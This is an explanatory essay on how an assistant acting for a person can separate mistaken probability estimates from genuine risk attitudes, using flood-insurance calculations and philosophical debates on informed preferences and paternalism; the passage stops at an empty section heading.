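# Separating mistaken beliefs from values when inferring a person's risk preferences

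## How one risky choice mixes probability estimates with attitudes to risk

A choice under risk is one whose results depend on events that nobody can foresee for certain, such as a flood, a side effect, or a fall in share prices. Economists and philosophers have long tried to infer what people are like from such choices. This is difficult because a choice depends on both how likely the person thinks each result is and how much they mind it. Somebody who pays a high price for insurance may dislike risk intensely or may overestimate the danger, and the purchase looks the same either way.

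This matters whenever one party (the assistant) makes or advises on a decision for another (the principal). The assistant could be a doctor, a financial adviser, a policy-maker or an AI system. If the principal overpaid for insurance because they dislike risk, an assistant that buys the same policy next year serves them well. If they overpaid because they misjudged the odds, the assistant repeats the mistake with their money.

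A decision not to buy insurance is as hard to interpret as a purchase. Wagner (2021), in *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance*, found that fewer than 60% of homeowners in high-risk flood zones in the United States buy flood insurance, even though premiums are only two-thirds of the cost of covering them. Netusil, Kousky and colleagues (2021), in *The Willingness to Pay for Flood Insurance*, surveyed residents of a floodplain and found they would pay 47% to 59% of the median premium. People who thought the risk was higher offered more, so beliefs clearly play some part, but the survey didn't rule out lack of money as another reason. Resources' *Why Don't More People Buy Flood Insurance?* asks whether the uninsured are too optimistic about floods or have some more rational reason.

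### The expected-utility formula

A belief, or subjective probability, is the probability a person assigns to an event. A utility is a number that measures how much the person values an outcome relative to others. A risk attitude is the person's willingness to accept a spread of possible outcomes in exchange for a better average.

The standard theory of choice under risk puts beliefs and utilities into one formula. Suppose an option can lead to outcomes x₁ to xₙ, and the person gives them probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The expected utility of the option is

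EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

and a person who follows the theory takes the option with the highest EU. Where the outcomes are amounts of wealth, the risk attitude sits in the shape of u. If u is a straight line, only the average matters and the person is risk-neutral. If u flattens out as wealth grows, each further dollar adds less than the one before, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, and the person will pay to avoid risk.

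In the expected utility formula, a person's probability estimate for each outcome is multiplied by that outcome's utility, and their choice depends only on how the sums of these products compare. An observer could therefore attribute a large product to either a high probability estimate or a large utility.

### One price, three explanations

Suppose a principal has $100,000 and may lose $50,000 of it in a flood. Based on the best evidence, the chance of a flood this year is 5%, so the expected loss is $2,500. The assistant knows that the principal would pay up to $5,000 for full coverage, twice the expected loss, and is trying to work out why.

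At the highest acceptable price the principal is indifferent between buying and not buying. Write w for wealth, L for the loss, z for that price and p for the believed probability of a flood:

u(w − z) = p·u(w − L) + (1 − p)·u(w)

Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*, build much of their survey around this equation, with an extra term for a deductible (the part of a loss that the policyholder still pays). Solving for the belief gives

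p = [u(w) − u(w − z)] / [u(w) − u(w − L)]

The believed probability equals the utility lost by paying the premium, divided by the utility that would be lost in a flood. The assistant has one observation, the $5,000, and two unknowns, the believed probability and the shape of u. For any reasonable shape of u, the equation gives a matching belief.

Economists often use utility functions with constant relative risk aversion, u(y) = y^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), with u(y) = ln y when ρ = 1. A higher ρ means more aversion to risk. Three of these functions are enough here.

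With ρ = 0, the principal is risk-neutral and the equation reduces to 5,000/50,000. This principal must believe that a flood has a 10% chance, twice what the evidence supports, so the apparent caution comes entirely from overestimating the odds.

With logarithmic utility, halving a person's wealth lowers their utility by the same amount, whatever they started with. The believed probability is then ln(100,000/95,000) divided by ln(100,000/50,000), or about 7.4%. This principal is somewhat risk-averse and also overestimates the probability.

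Suppose instead that the principal correctly estimates the probability at 5%. The equation then holds when ρ is about 2.1. At that value, a dollar is worth more than four times as much to someone with $50,000 as to someone with $100,000, which implies a strong but not bizarre dislike of large losses.

Now let the assistant replace each belief with 5% and leave each utility function alone.

| Utility | Believed chance of flood | Highest price before correction | Highest price at 5% | Buy at $4,000? |
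|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral (ρ = 0) | 10% | $5,000 | $2,500 | No |
| Logarithmic (ρ = 1) | about 7.4% | $5,000 | about $3,406 | No |
| ρ of about 2.1 | 5% | $5,000 | $5,000 | Yes |

If an insurer quotes $4,000, an assistant working from the corrected belief should buy only for the principal with ρ of about 2.1. But all three principals made the same choice, so the assistant cannot tell from that choice which one it is working for.

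Barseghyan and colleagues show that one willingness to pay is consistent with a whole curve of pairs of believed probability and risk aversion, along which the believed probability falls as risk aversion rises. A fourth example, further down the curve, is a principal with ρ = 4 who believes the chance of a flood is only about 2.4%. This person would also pay at most $5,000, but would pay roughly $9,500 once that belief was corrected. So the assistant can't assume that people who pay a lot for insurance are overestimating the danger, since some may be underestimating it.

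### Closing the gap by assumption

Researchers who estimate risk preferences have mostly picked a point on the curve by assumption. According to Barseghyan and colleagues, one common approach assumes that people's beliefs are correct and attributes everything else to risk attitude, while another assumes that people are risk-neutral and attributes everything to belief. An assistant that learnt from past choices using either approach would treat our three principals identically. If it assumed correct beliefs, it would conclude that each has a ρ of about 2.1 and buy cover at $4,000 for all of them, so two would overpay. If it assumed risk neutrality, it would conclude that each believes the chance of a flood is 10%, correct that to 5%, and leave all three uninsured, including the one who had the odds right and badly wanted the cover.

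Researchers more often assume that beliefs are correct, which Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, calls "hopelessly optimistic" as a general rule. He shows that the same problem arises outside insurance, in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have interpreted this as a taste for fairness. Manski considers six types of proposer, combining two utility functions (one purely selfish, one that weights both players' payoffs equally) with three beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six offer exactly half, so an even split could come from a fair-minded proposer or from a selfish one who thinks that stingy offers will probably be rejected.

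A second choice, between policies with different deductibles, can help separate beliefs from risk attitudes in the flood example, and so in principle can asking people for their probabilities. But even with a complete record of someone's bets, an observer can separate the two only by also assuming that money is worth the same to the person whichever event occurs. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) uses the example of a wife betting on whether her husband will recover from an illness. How readily she bets depends on how likely she thinks his recovery is and on how much money would mean to her if he recovers compared with if he doesn't. Economists call this state-dependent utility. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that once an observer allows for it, any probability strictly between 0 and 1 can represent the same preferences if paired with suitable utilities.

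The same problem can arise in the flood example. Suppose a principal correctly believes that the chance of a flood is 5%, and values each extra dollar equally within a given situation, but values a dollar a little over twice as much when the house is flooded as when it is dry. This principal will place the same bets on the flood as the risk-neutral principal who believes the chance is 10%, even though only the risk-neutral principal has a mistaken belief to correct.

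Risk attitude can mean the curvature of utility, as in the three explanations above, or a separate weighting that gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (Neth, 2019) illustrates this weighting with Bob, who values every cent equally and believes a coin is fair, but will pay at most 10 cents for a bet that yields a dollar on heads.

### What makes a belief mistaken

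The "true" 5% in the example is shorthand for the probability that the best available evidence supports. Nobody can look up the real chance that a particular house will flood, so people have to infer it from river records, maps and the height of the ground floor. A belief is mistaken when it differs from the probability supported by the best available evidence.

Outcomes don't settle whether the 5% estimate was right. A flood in January wouldn't show that it was too low, and a long dry spell is weaker evidence that it was too high than people tend to think. At 5% a year, with each year independent, a house has about a 60% chance of going ten years without a flood. A principal who concludes from a dry decade that the river is harmless has a mistaken belief, even if the eleventh year is also dry.

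The standard is as demanding for the assistant as for the principal. Manski observes that ordinary people estimating a probability face the same problems of inference as the economists who study them, and that economists often can't learn much about the probabilities they want. His example is young people deciding whether to stay in education, who have to guess how schooling will affect their earnings, a question labour economists still argue about. Where experts disagree, the evidence may support only a range of estimates, and it is hard to justify calling a belief inside that range mistaken. The principal may also know things that the assistant doesn't. If water came into the cellar last spring and no flood map records it, that incident is part of the best available evidence, and the principal's estimate of 10% may be closer to right than the assistant's 5%.

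Misjudging a probability is also different from not knowing the options or the possible outcomes. Barseghyan and colleagues give the example of a gambler who puts $10 on black at roulette. They calculate that this bet loses about 53 cents on average, while $10 on a single number loses about 26 cents, assuming a winning number pays $360. If the gambler considered both bets, choosing black meant accepting a larger average loss to reduce risk. If the only alternative considered was not betting, the gambler accepted an average loss of 53 cents to take a risk. Whether the gambler seems cautious or reckless therefore depends on which alternatives they considered, and they could have known the odds perfectly in either case.

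People may also not have considered every possible outcome. Studies of property insurance typically assume that households think about having no loss or one loss in a year, although two or three are possible. A principal deciding on flood insurance might not know that a cheaper policy with a deductible is on sale, or might never have considered that a flood could mean six months in rented rooms. Correcting their probability estimate from 10% to 5% would not tell them about either. The assistant would have to tell them about the missing option or outcome and then find out how much they care about it, because they may have no existing preference to infer.

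### Three views of what the assistant should do

Suppose the assistant has somehow established which principal it is acting for, and that a plain error about the odds explains the $5,000. It still can't determine by estimation whether to judge the person's welfare by their incorrect beliefs or by more objective probabilities, a question that Barseghyan and colleagues note economists also face at this point.

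One view is that the assistant should correct the beliefs and keep the values. It takes the principal's utilities and risk attitude as given, uses the better probability, and declines the $4,000 policy for the two principals who overestimated the chance of a flood. A rival view leaves the judgement of the odds to the person. All three principals would willingly pay $4,000, and it is their money and their house, so on this view the assistant should buy the policy for all three unless they change their minds. Others doubt that anyone can separate beliefs from values cleanly enough for either approach to make sense, partly because people may have pure risk attitudes, meaning caution that isn't explained by valuing each additional dollar less. If they are right, the table above is fundamentally misleading, because it assumes that an assistant can change the figure in the belief column and leave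 everything else about the principal unchanged.

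## The case for keeping a person's values and correcting their beliefs

The justification for declining the $4,000 flood policy on behalf of a principal who overestimated the danger is that the principal would have declined it too, had they known the odds. Philosophers and economists have developed this idea mainly in theories of well-being, which are about what makes a person's life go well for them. On these theories, a person's informed preferences determine what is good for them. These are the preferences they would have with their relevant false beliefs corrected and the gaps in their knowledge filled.

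### Actual and informed preferences

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1982), the economist John Harsanyi starts from a principle he calls preference autonomy, which holds that in deciding what is good for somebody, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Because he also accepts that people sometimes want things that are bad for them, he distinguishes manifest preferences from true ones. Manifest preferences are those a person's behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have with "all the relevant factual information", the greatest care in reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. Where the two conflict, Harsanyi sides with the true preferences, and he thinks this respects autonomy because the standard still comes from the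 person.

The philosopher Richard Brandt turned the idea into a test. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he imagined a person going through "cognitive psychotherapy", in which they repeatedly and vividly call to mind the facts that bear on a desire. Loeb (1995) quotes Brandt's rough description of the process, "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". A desire counts as rational if it survives this process. Murphy (1999) notes that Brandt requires only established facts, so the person doesn't have to know everything.

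James Griffin's *Well-Being* (1986) puts more weight on understanding: an informed desire is one that a person forms by appreciating what its object is really like. Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992) borrows Griffin's example of Sigmund Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness and said, "I prefer to think in torment than not to be able to think clearly." Most patients would choose differently, but Freud knew what the drugs would do. He had no false belief to correct, so a doctor who sedated him would have been overriding his values.

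In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton imagined an adviser, A+, who is a person A given complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, along with faultless reasoning about means. What is good for A is what A+ "would want his non-idealized self A to want" if he found himself in A's actual circumstances. Railton words it this way because A+ may want different things for himself. For instance, A+ has no use for more information but might well want A to get some. Railton's example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller with an upset stomach who craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

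### Wanting the wrong means

A medical case from Harsanyi illustrates the main argument for informed preferences. Ron has pneumonia, and drug A is the best treatment for it. He asks for drug B because he mistakenly believes it is the best, but B would do almost nothing for him. He wants B only in order to recover, so a doctor who gives it to him frustrates the desire that led him to ask. His request is good evidence of what he believes about the two drugs but very poor evidence that he values B.

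Honouring Ron's request isn't obviously more respectful than refusing it, because his preferences conflict. He prefers B to A and recovery to illness, and given how the drugs work, no doctor can satisfy both preferences. Ron holds the first only because of the second.

An AI system that learns what people want from their behaviour faces the same difficulty. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) describes Ben, who takes a can of anchovies off a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. An assistant that puts anchovies on next week's shopping list could be repeating his mistake.

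De Font-Reaulx gives a formula that separates wanting something for itself from wanting it for its effects:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here V(o) is the total value a person places on an outcome o, r(o) is the value it has for them in itself, and each Impact term is the difference that o makes, by the person's own beliefs, to the expected value of something else they care about. Miriam is considering a flu vaccination. Its impact on whether she catches flu works out as

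(chance of flu without it − chance of flu with it) × (value of staying well − value of having flu)

Suppose that Miriam values staying well 100 units more than having flu, and that the time and discomfort of the injection amount to a loss of 2 units. If she believes that the injection would lower her chance of flu from 10% to 9%, she expects a benefit of 1 unit and refuses. If the best evidence is that it would lower her chance from 10% to 5%, the expected benefit is 5 units, so with her belief corrected and her values unchanged, she should accept.

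The r(o) term is needed because a person may like an option for itself, apart from what they expect it to achieve. Lonnie wants the milk partly for a taste of home, which it really would give him, and that still counts after his belief about his stomach is corrected. In Railton's example, Lonnie-Plus also takes account of how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids. An assistant likewise has to find out whether a principal likes a thing or only expects it to work. This can be difficult because people come to like things they first chose only as a means. Harsanyi gives the example of an engineering student who takes up mathematics because it is useful and ends up interested in it for its own sake.

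### Paternalism about means only

Overruling Ron's choice of drug for his own good is still a kind of paternalism. The usual defence is that it is paternalism about means only, because the doctor accepts Ron's goal and overrides only his judgement of how to reach it. Thoma (2023) sets out this defence in *Merely Means Paternalist?*. When a preference for a means rests on a false belief, we don't generally think satisfying it always makes the person better off. People also tend to know their own ends better than others do, whereas a policy-maker may have more accurate beliefs, such as those about an activity's health effects, and may know that they are more accurate. The common grounds for deferring to people, which the next section discusses, therefore seem weaker here.

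Thoma sets two conditions. The policy-maker needs a reliable way of telling what the person's ends are, and must be confident of judging better than the person how to reach them. The second condition rules out substituting one reasonable choice for another. If two roads lead to a traveller's destination equally well and she would take the left one, sending her down the right one doesn't help her. An assistant that makes this kind of substitution takes the decision away from its principal without benefiting them.

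Thoma argues that the defence fails for a method that also removes people's risk attitudes. Belief correction treats the risk attitude as the principal's own and leaves it unchanged.

### Belief correction step by step

For a choice under risk, belief correction goes like this:

1. Find out what probabilities the principal had in mind when they made the choices that the assistant has observed.
2. Using those probabilities, work out which utilities and risk attitude would explain the choices.
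3. Replace the principal's probabilities with the ones that the best available evidence supports.
4. Recompute the choice from the new probabilities and the old utilities and risk attitude.

The assistant changes only the probabilities in the expected-utility formula. If the principal's risk attitude includes a separate weighting for bad outcomes, the assistant keeps that weighting and applies it to the corrected probabilities.

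An assistant that doesn't first find out what a person believes about the odds can misjudge their values. Harsanyi describes a Mr X who pays $5 for a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $1,000. He infers that winning $1,000 must matter at least 1,000 times as much to Mr X as losing $5, although it is only 200 times as much money, and suggests that Mr X may badly need a deposit for a car. That inference is reasonable if Mr X knows the odds. But if he thinks the chance is 1 in 200, he could pay $5 without any special need for the prize. In that case, an assistant that assumed he knew the odds would keep buying him tickets, when asking him about the odds would have led it to stop.

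Recomputing the choice doesn't change what the principal believes. A homeowner who still thinks there is a 10% chance of a flood may lie awake every time it rains, and the distress is real even though the belief behind it is false. Harsanyi says that how much such feelings count should depend on the person's informed preferences, which will presumably give them less weight than feelings based on correct information. They still have some weight, so peace of mind could justify paying somewhat more than the corrected price, unless the assistant can end the worry by explaining the odds.

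The procedure also doesn't help with failures that don't involve a mistaken belief. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone smoke who does so only because they falsely believe it has negligible effects on their health, and leaves the question open. An informed-preference theory implies that it should not, because this person would not smoke if they knew the facts. But Harsanyi also describes Jack, who has weighed the risks and decided to quit, yet still smokes whenever he feels the urge. Jack's beliefs are accurate, so an assistant that hid his cigarettes would need some other justification, such as his having asked it to.

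### Correcting one belief or learning everything

Belief correction changes a few of a person's probabilities and nothing else about them. Many informed-preference theories go much further, to what we can call full idealisation. *On the limits of idealized values* gives examples of what a person might do in such theories: get all the relevant information, imagine the facts vividly, or carry a long process of reflection and argument to its limit. Railton's A+ is an idealisation of this kind.

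The best-known version for AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a proposal about what a very powerful AI should aim at. Roughly, the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had developed further together. It would then act where those wishes agree. Correcting a belief about floods is a far smaller change. Yudkowsky intended his procedure to be able to change people's values as well as their beliefs.

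Full information causes a problem for choices under risk. Suppose that A+ knows all the facts about A's circumstances and all the laws of nature. He may then know whether the river will flood this year. If so, he would want A to buy insurance only in years when it floods, and A's risk attitude, which the assistant was trying to respect, would play no part in his advice. By that standard, which nobody can act on, insuring a house at a fair price is a mistake in any year without a flood.

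Harsanyi avoids the problem by changing what "informed" means for future events. He says nobody can really predict the future, so the most anyone can do is list the likely scenarios and give them reasonable probabilities based on the best information available. Belief correction needs this standard because it puts the principal in the position of a well-informed person who still doesn't know what will happen, so how much they mind the risk matters again.

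### Would the informed person still be a good judge?

Philosophers have criticised full idealisation for decades. Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) calls the approach unworkable. To compare the lives open to her, a fully informed person would have to know what each is like from the inside, which she can't learn just by reading about them. But experiencing some lives requires not knowing about others. Someone who remembers twenty years in a big city can't experience life in a closed religious community as its members do. An adviser who had somehow sampled every life might also see the actual person's limited existence much as we would see the prospect of severe brain damage, and decide that she was better off dead.

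Rosati (1995), who calls these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts, makes two objections, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review. One is that the adviser may care about things the actual person does not. For example, if someone freely tells her friends their faults, her adviser must have empathy to understand how uncomfortable this makes them. If she has no empathy herself, it is unclear why the wishes of this more empathetic adviser should matter to her. This threatens much of the appeal of basing well-being on desires. As Noggle (1999) points out in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, part of that appeal is that such an account explains why a person's well-being is good for that person.

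Her other objection is that the adviser may be incoherent. Choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of what Norlin calls "resolute obtuseness" means choosing which tastes to have, unlike choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, which leaves your tastes unchanged. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that they might have no settled personality on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that this shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. That seems right, but a standard that nobody can imagine applying isn't much use to an assistant.

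Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, raises a different problem, which is that people can represent the same fact in more than one way. In Brandt's example, a Harvard professor weighing a job offer in Los Angeles is supposed to ask what he would prefer after vividly representing all the facts. He could read average commuting times in a table or spend a hot afternoon stuck on the freeway, and he might want different things afterwards. If no way of representing the facts is uniquely ideal, the test may not give him a single answer. Even if he gets one, it may not last. *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* points out that even a fully informed person could change their intrinsic preferences.

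Narrow correction avoids most of these objections. Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require the person to know everything, and that Rosati might accept an account limited to what the person can know. Rosati herself appeals to ordinary conditions in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Learning that the chance of a flood is 5% and not 10% doesn't turn anyone into a different person. The assistant also doesn't have to consult an imaginary adviser, since it calculates with utilities the principal already has.

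Velleman's objection, that what an informed person would choose depends on how the information is presented, is harder to answer. A 5% chance of a flood each year is the same risk as a roughly 40% chance of at least one flood in ten years, if the years are independent, but the second figure sounds worse and might lead the same person to buy insurance. An assistant that claims to do what its principal would do if informed must therefore specify how the principal would be informed. It could instead rely on the calculation, which gives the same result however the risk is worded, but then it couldn't promise that the principal would agree with that result. A later section examines the evidence on whether people do choose differently after learning the odds.

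Measuring utilities also brings back some of the trouble, because the utilities in the calculation come from choices the principal made under one description or another. Railton concedes that even asking people to reflect on their preferences tends to affect the preferences they express. He recommends caution about claims that ignore this, but doesn't think it is enough to justify general scepticism.

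The narrow version is also less narrow than it looks, because utilities can depend on beliefs. As de Font-Reaulx points out, a utility function can record that someone values one outcome more than another, but not that they value it because of something else. Suppose an assistant learns only that its principal gets a certain utility from smoking. That number already reflects the principal's false belief about health, so the assistant has no separate probability to correct. It would have to know how much the principal values pleasure and health separately, then use better evidence to work out how smoking affects each. The utility of "a flooded house" likewise depends partly on what people believe about mould and repair bills. Each time the assistant breaks an outcome down, it finds more beliefs to correct, and if it never stops it ends up with full idealisation. It could sensibly stop once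 the remaining beliefs look sound or correcting them wouldn't change the choice.

### Outcomes the person has never experienced

Sometimes people don't know what an outcome would be like to live through. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), argues that people can't know this in advance for certain experiences, and so can't work out how much they would value them. Her best-known example is having a first child. The experience may also change what a person cares about, so the values they used to make the choice may differ from those they hold afterward.

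A patient may know accurately how likely an operation is to leave them deaf but have no idea how much they would mind. In the expected-utility formula, they are missing u(x), the utility of the outcome. Correcting p, its probability, doesn't supply u(x), so any expected utility they calculate is still a guess.

One response is to ask people who have had the experience. Harsanyi says we know that friendship is good for us from our own experience or from other people's reports of theirs. Such reports help, but people react differently to the same event, and the principal doesn't know in advance whose reaction theirs will resemble. A parent may also be glad they had children partly because parenthood changed their values.

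The assistant could also treat how much a person would mind a loss as something to forecast. Suppose a homeowner who has never been flooded expects a flood to be a nuisance, while most of the neighbours whose houses did flood describe it as the worst year of their lives. The assistant could replace the homeowner's estimate with one based on the neighbours' experience and buy more flood insurance. Although this formally resembles correcting a probability, it overrules the homeowner about how much they would mind a flood. The defence that the assistant is paternalistic only about means relies on people being good judges of how much they would mind things. The assistant would do better to pass on what the neighbours said and see whether the homeowner changes their mind.

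### Whose probabilities count as correct

Correcting a person's beliefs also requires someone to supply the correct probabilities. Harsanyi wants them chosen in the light of "the best information available to us", but it is unclear who "us" is. The assistant, the principal and the local water authority may all have different information.

In some cases, it hardly matters which expert's estimate is used to correct a person's beliefs. Railton uses the decay of a uranium sample as an analogy for his theory of value. People may guess different probabilities for a certain rate of decay, but anyone who knew the physics and the starting conditions would arrive at the same figure, which he sets at one fifth. By contrast, two competent hydrologists with the same river records can use different models and reach different probabilities of a flood.

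An assistant can at least check whether the experts' disagreement affects the choice. For the principal with logarithmic utility in the flood example, the $4,000 policy is worth buying if the chance of a flood is above about 5.9%. If the experts' estimates range from 3% to 5%, declining is better on every estimate, so the assistant doesn't need to decide which expert is right.

If the experts' estimates run from 4% to 8%, whether to buy the policy depends on which expert the assistant follows. At the 6% midpoint the policy is just worth buying, and giving slightly more weight to the lower estimate reverses the result. The principal's own estimate of about 7.4% also falls within the range, so an assistant that declined the policy would be acting on its own opinion about the river and couldn't defend that as correcting an error.

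## The case for leaving the judgement of the odds to the person

Some philosophers and economists would object to the assistant declining the policy even if every hydrologist agreed that the chance of a flood was 5%. They think the principal should judge how likely a flood is and decide whether to buy the policy. Declining on the principal's behalf would be paternalism, which they find objectionable even when the assistant has the better estimate and shares the principal's aims.

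### Restricting liberty and substituting judgement

Many definitions of paternalism involve interference with a person's liberty. *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (Groll, 2012) quotes several. In Richard Arneson's, paternalistic policies restrict a person's liberty solely for that person's own good, against their present will or an earlier commitment. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, X acts paternalistically towards Y when X interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy without Y's consent, and only because X believes it will do Y good. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets for their own safety fits both definitions.

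Declining a flood policy less obviously restricts anybody's liberty, since the principal can still ring the insurer. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar case, in which a father doubts one child's financial sense, so he leaves the money to another child with instructions to use it in the first child's interests. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what freedom the father has taken away, but he has clearly substituted his own judgement for the child's. Thoma gives the example of a government that hands out benefits in kind instead of money. Recipients have more options than they would with no benefit, but people often consider the policy paternalistic.

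Seana Shiffrin's account fits these cases better. As Groll quotes her, conduct may be paternalist if the motive is that the paternalist "knows better than the agent, or may better implement" something the agent has the authority to do for herself. The paternalist substitutes their judgement for the agent's on a matter that is the agent's to decide. They don't have to restrict her liberty, or even be trying to benefit her. Cholbi (2016) defends a view of this kind in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*. He finds the beginnings of both definitions in John Stuart Mill, who opposed interfering with people's liberty but also contrasted compelling them with reasoning with them.

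On a definition like Shiffrin's, an act can be paternalistic even if it respects the person's ends. Ron and his doctor both want him to recover, but the choice of drug is his. If she gives him drug A against his wishes, she makes that choice for him, based on her own estimate of what the drugs do. An assistant does the same with a financial decision when it replaces a principal's estimate of 10% with 5% and declines the policy. The means-paternalist defence rebuts the objection that the assistant is imposing its values, but not the objection that it is taking over the principal's decision.

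Whether an assistant is being paternalistic also depends on its reasons. Groll imagines Eleanor, a company owner who bans trans fats from the staff cafeteria purely for her employees' good, although they all oppose the ban. He expects many readers to find this unjustified, but if she had done it to cut the company's health-care costs, it wouldn't be paternalism. Similarly, an assistant that declines the flood policy because the principal's account is empty is not being paternalistic.

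### How well the grounds for deference cover a factual mistake

Thoma distinguishes four common reasons for deferring to people about their own good. These are mostly arguments about how people should live, and some are much weaker when applied to beliefs about rivers.

If a person's well-being consists in getting what they actually prefer, then deferring to their choices benefits them. But Thoma thinks that the only plausible theories of this kind count preferences about ultimate ends, and on those theories Ron gains nothing from drug B merely because he asked for it. Even economists who want to measure welfare by people's own choices make exceptions for plain mistakes. *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma 2021) gives the example of a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who passes over a mince pie, not knowing that it contains no meat. An economist should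 disregard that choice if there is compelling evidence of both the sweet tooth and the ignorance. Requiring such evidence still protects the principal to some extent, because their offer for flood cover isn't enough on its own to justify setting their judgement aside.

People also tend to know more than outsiders do about what is good for them. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Sunstein, 2020) traces this argument to Mill, who thought that ordinary people know far more about their own affairs than anyone else does. Sunstein counters it with the economist Douglas Bernheim's distinction between direct judgements, which are about ends, and indirect judgements, which are about means. Bernheim's example is Norma, who prefers apples to pears but picks a red box that turns out to contain a pear. She is the authority on her own tastes, but that doesn't help her know what is in the box. Similarly, a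 homeowner's self-knowledge doesn't help much in judging the chance of a flood.

Still, outsiders can be wrong about the facts of a particular case. Mill warned that they rely on general presumptions and may misapply them to individuals. For example, a flood map may be accurate for a district but wrong about one house in it. Outsiders can also see a factual mistake where there isn't one. Sunstein describes Sarah Masters, who buys a car and turns down a $75 safety package that includes a rear-view camera. He suggests that she may lack information or be unrealistically optimistic. But she may also know the risk and have a better use for the $75.

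Sunstein himself doubts that Bernheim's distinction can limit paternalism very much. He argues that regulators almost always deal with indirect judgements, and that even a preference for apples over pears may involve one, since few people value apples as an end in themselves. This should worry anyone who wants to correct only beliefs about means, because if nearly every choice depends partly on such a belief, permission to correct those beliefs extends to nearly every choice.

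A third argument for deference is that the state should stay neutral between competing ideas of the good life. This doesn't seem to apply to a 5% estimate of flood risk, which isn't an idea of the good life. It matters more when a factual belief is part of a way of living, as when a patient refuses treatment because they expect God to heal them. Thoma also suggests extending neutrality to reasonable choices of means, and the same reasoning could cover any estimate within the range that the evidence supports, but not a belief that the evidence rules out.

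The remaining reason to defer is that failing to do so wrongs the person, even if it does them no harm. Jonathan Quong holds that paternalism is insulting because it involves a negative judgement about someone's ability to run their own life. But an assistant that has seen a flood map and knows that its principal has not can believe the principal is misinformed without thinking less of their abilities. Any insult would lie in acting on the map without showing it to them. The insult is clearer when the principal has studied the map and disagrees with it, and the assistant acts on it anyway.

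### Authority over a decision

Shiffrin and Groll argue that what matters is whose decision it is. This argument loses the least force when only a fact is in dispute. Groll's main example is Bob, who needs surgery to fit a feeding tube after a stroke. Bob understands that the risks are minimal and the benefits substantial, but he doesn't think the operation is worth the risk. Groll assumes everyone will agree that the doctor must not operate.

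He then changes the story. This time the doctor weighs Bob's refusal along with everything else that affects his good, concludes that he is better off without the surgery because he doesn't want it, and tells him that she has decided against it. Bob gets what he wants because he wants it, but he can still object that the decision wasn't hers to make. In Groll's terms, the doctor treated Bob's will as substantially decisive, meaning that it outweighed the other considerations about his good. She should have treated it as structurally decisive, meaning that it settled the matter without any such weighing.

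An assistant could make the same mistake while buying the $4,000 policy. If it buys only because it calculates that the principal's peace of mind justifies the extra cost, its obedience depends on that calculation, and it would have declined at a slightly higher price.

The assistant can defer in this way without believing that the chance of a flood is 10%. Groll contrasts authority over what to do with authority over what is true. If the doctor knows that a claim is false, she has no reason to believe it just because Bob makes it. But she can have a reason to follow his instruction even if she knows that doing so won't benefit him. A principal who says "there's a 10% chance of a flood, so buy the policy" is making a claim about the river, which the assistant can reject, and giving an instruction, which on this view it should carry out.

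Bob isn't mistaken about anything, though, so his case doesn't settle what to do about a factual error. Groll also describes Carl, who needs the same operation and refuses it just as firmly. Carl is confused about where he is, has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor and doesn't adequately grasp the risks and benefits. Because he isn't competent to decide, his surrogate should weigh his refusal as one part of what is good for him, but need not treat it as final. Like Carl, a principal who has the odds badly wrong fails to grasp the risk, but they are arguably still competent, because competence depends on what a person can understand. The homeowner could follow the evidence if somebody showed it to them, and if one wrong number were enough to make someone incompetent, almost everyone would be.

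Defenders of means paternalism can accept all this and still say that they respect people in the way that matters most, by not interfering with their ends. Cholbi partly agrees. He imagines a recovering alcoholic who deceives her adult son to stop him drinking. She might hide from him that alcohol is appealing at all, or exaggerate its dangers so that he decides against it. Or, if he has already decided to abstain, she might hide a heavy-drinking friend's invitation to a bar. Cholbi thinks hiding the invitation is the least objectionable of these, because she shares her son's goal and doubts only his ability to carry it out. Correcting a person's estimate of the odds of a flood is closest to this case, so a smaller benefit should be enough to justify it than to justify imposing a new goal.

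Cholbi still counts interfering with a person's judgement as a wrong that needs justifying, even when the person is reasoning badly. He takes respect to mean keeping to the boundary between agents, and people don't lose that boundary by judging imperfectly. His ranking also assumes that the end stays the same. When the ends differ, someone might object more to interference with how they get to their chosen church than to interference with which pasta they buy.

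### Counting opportunities

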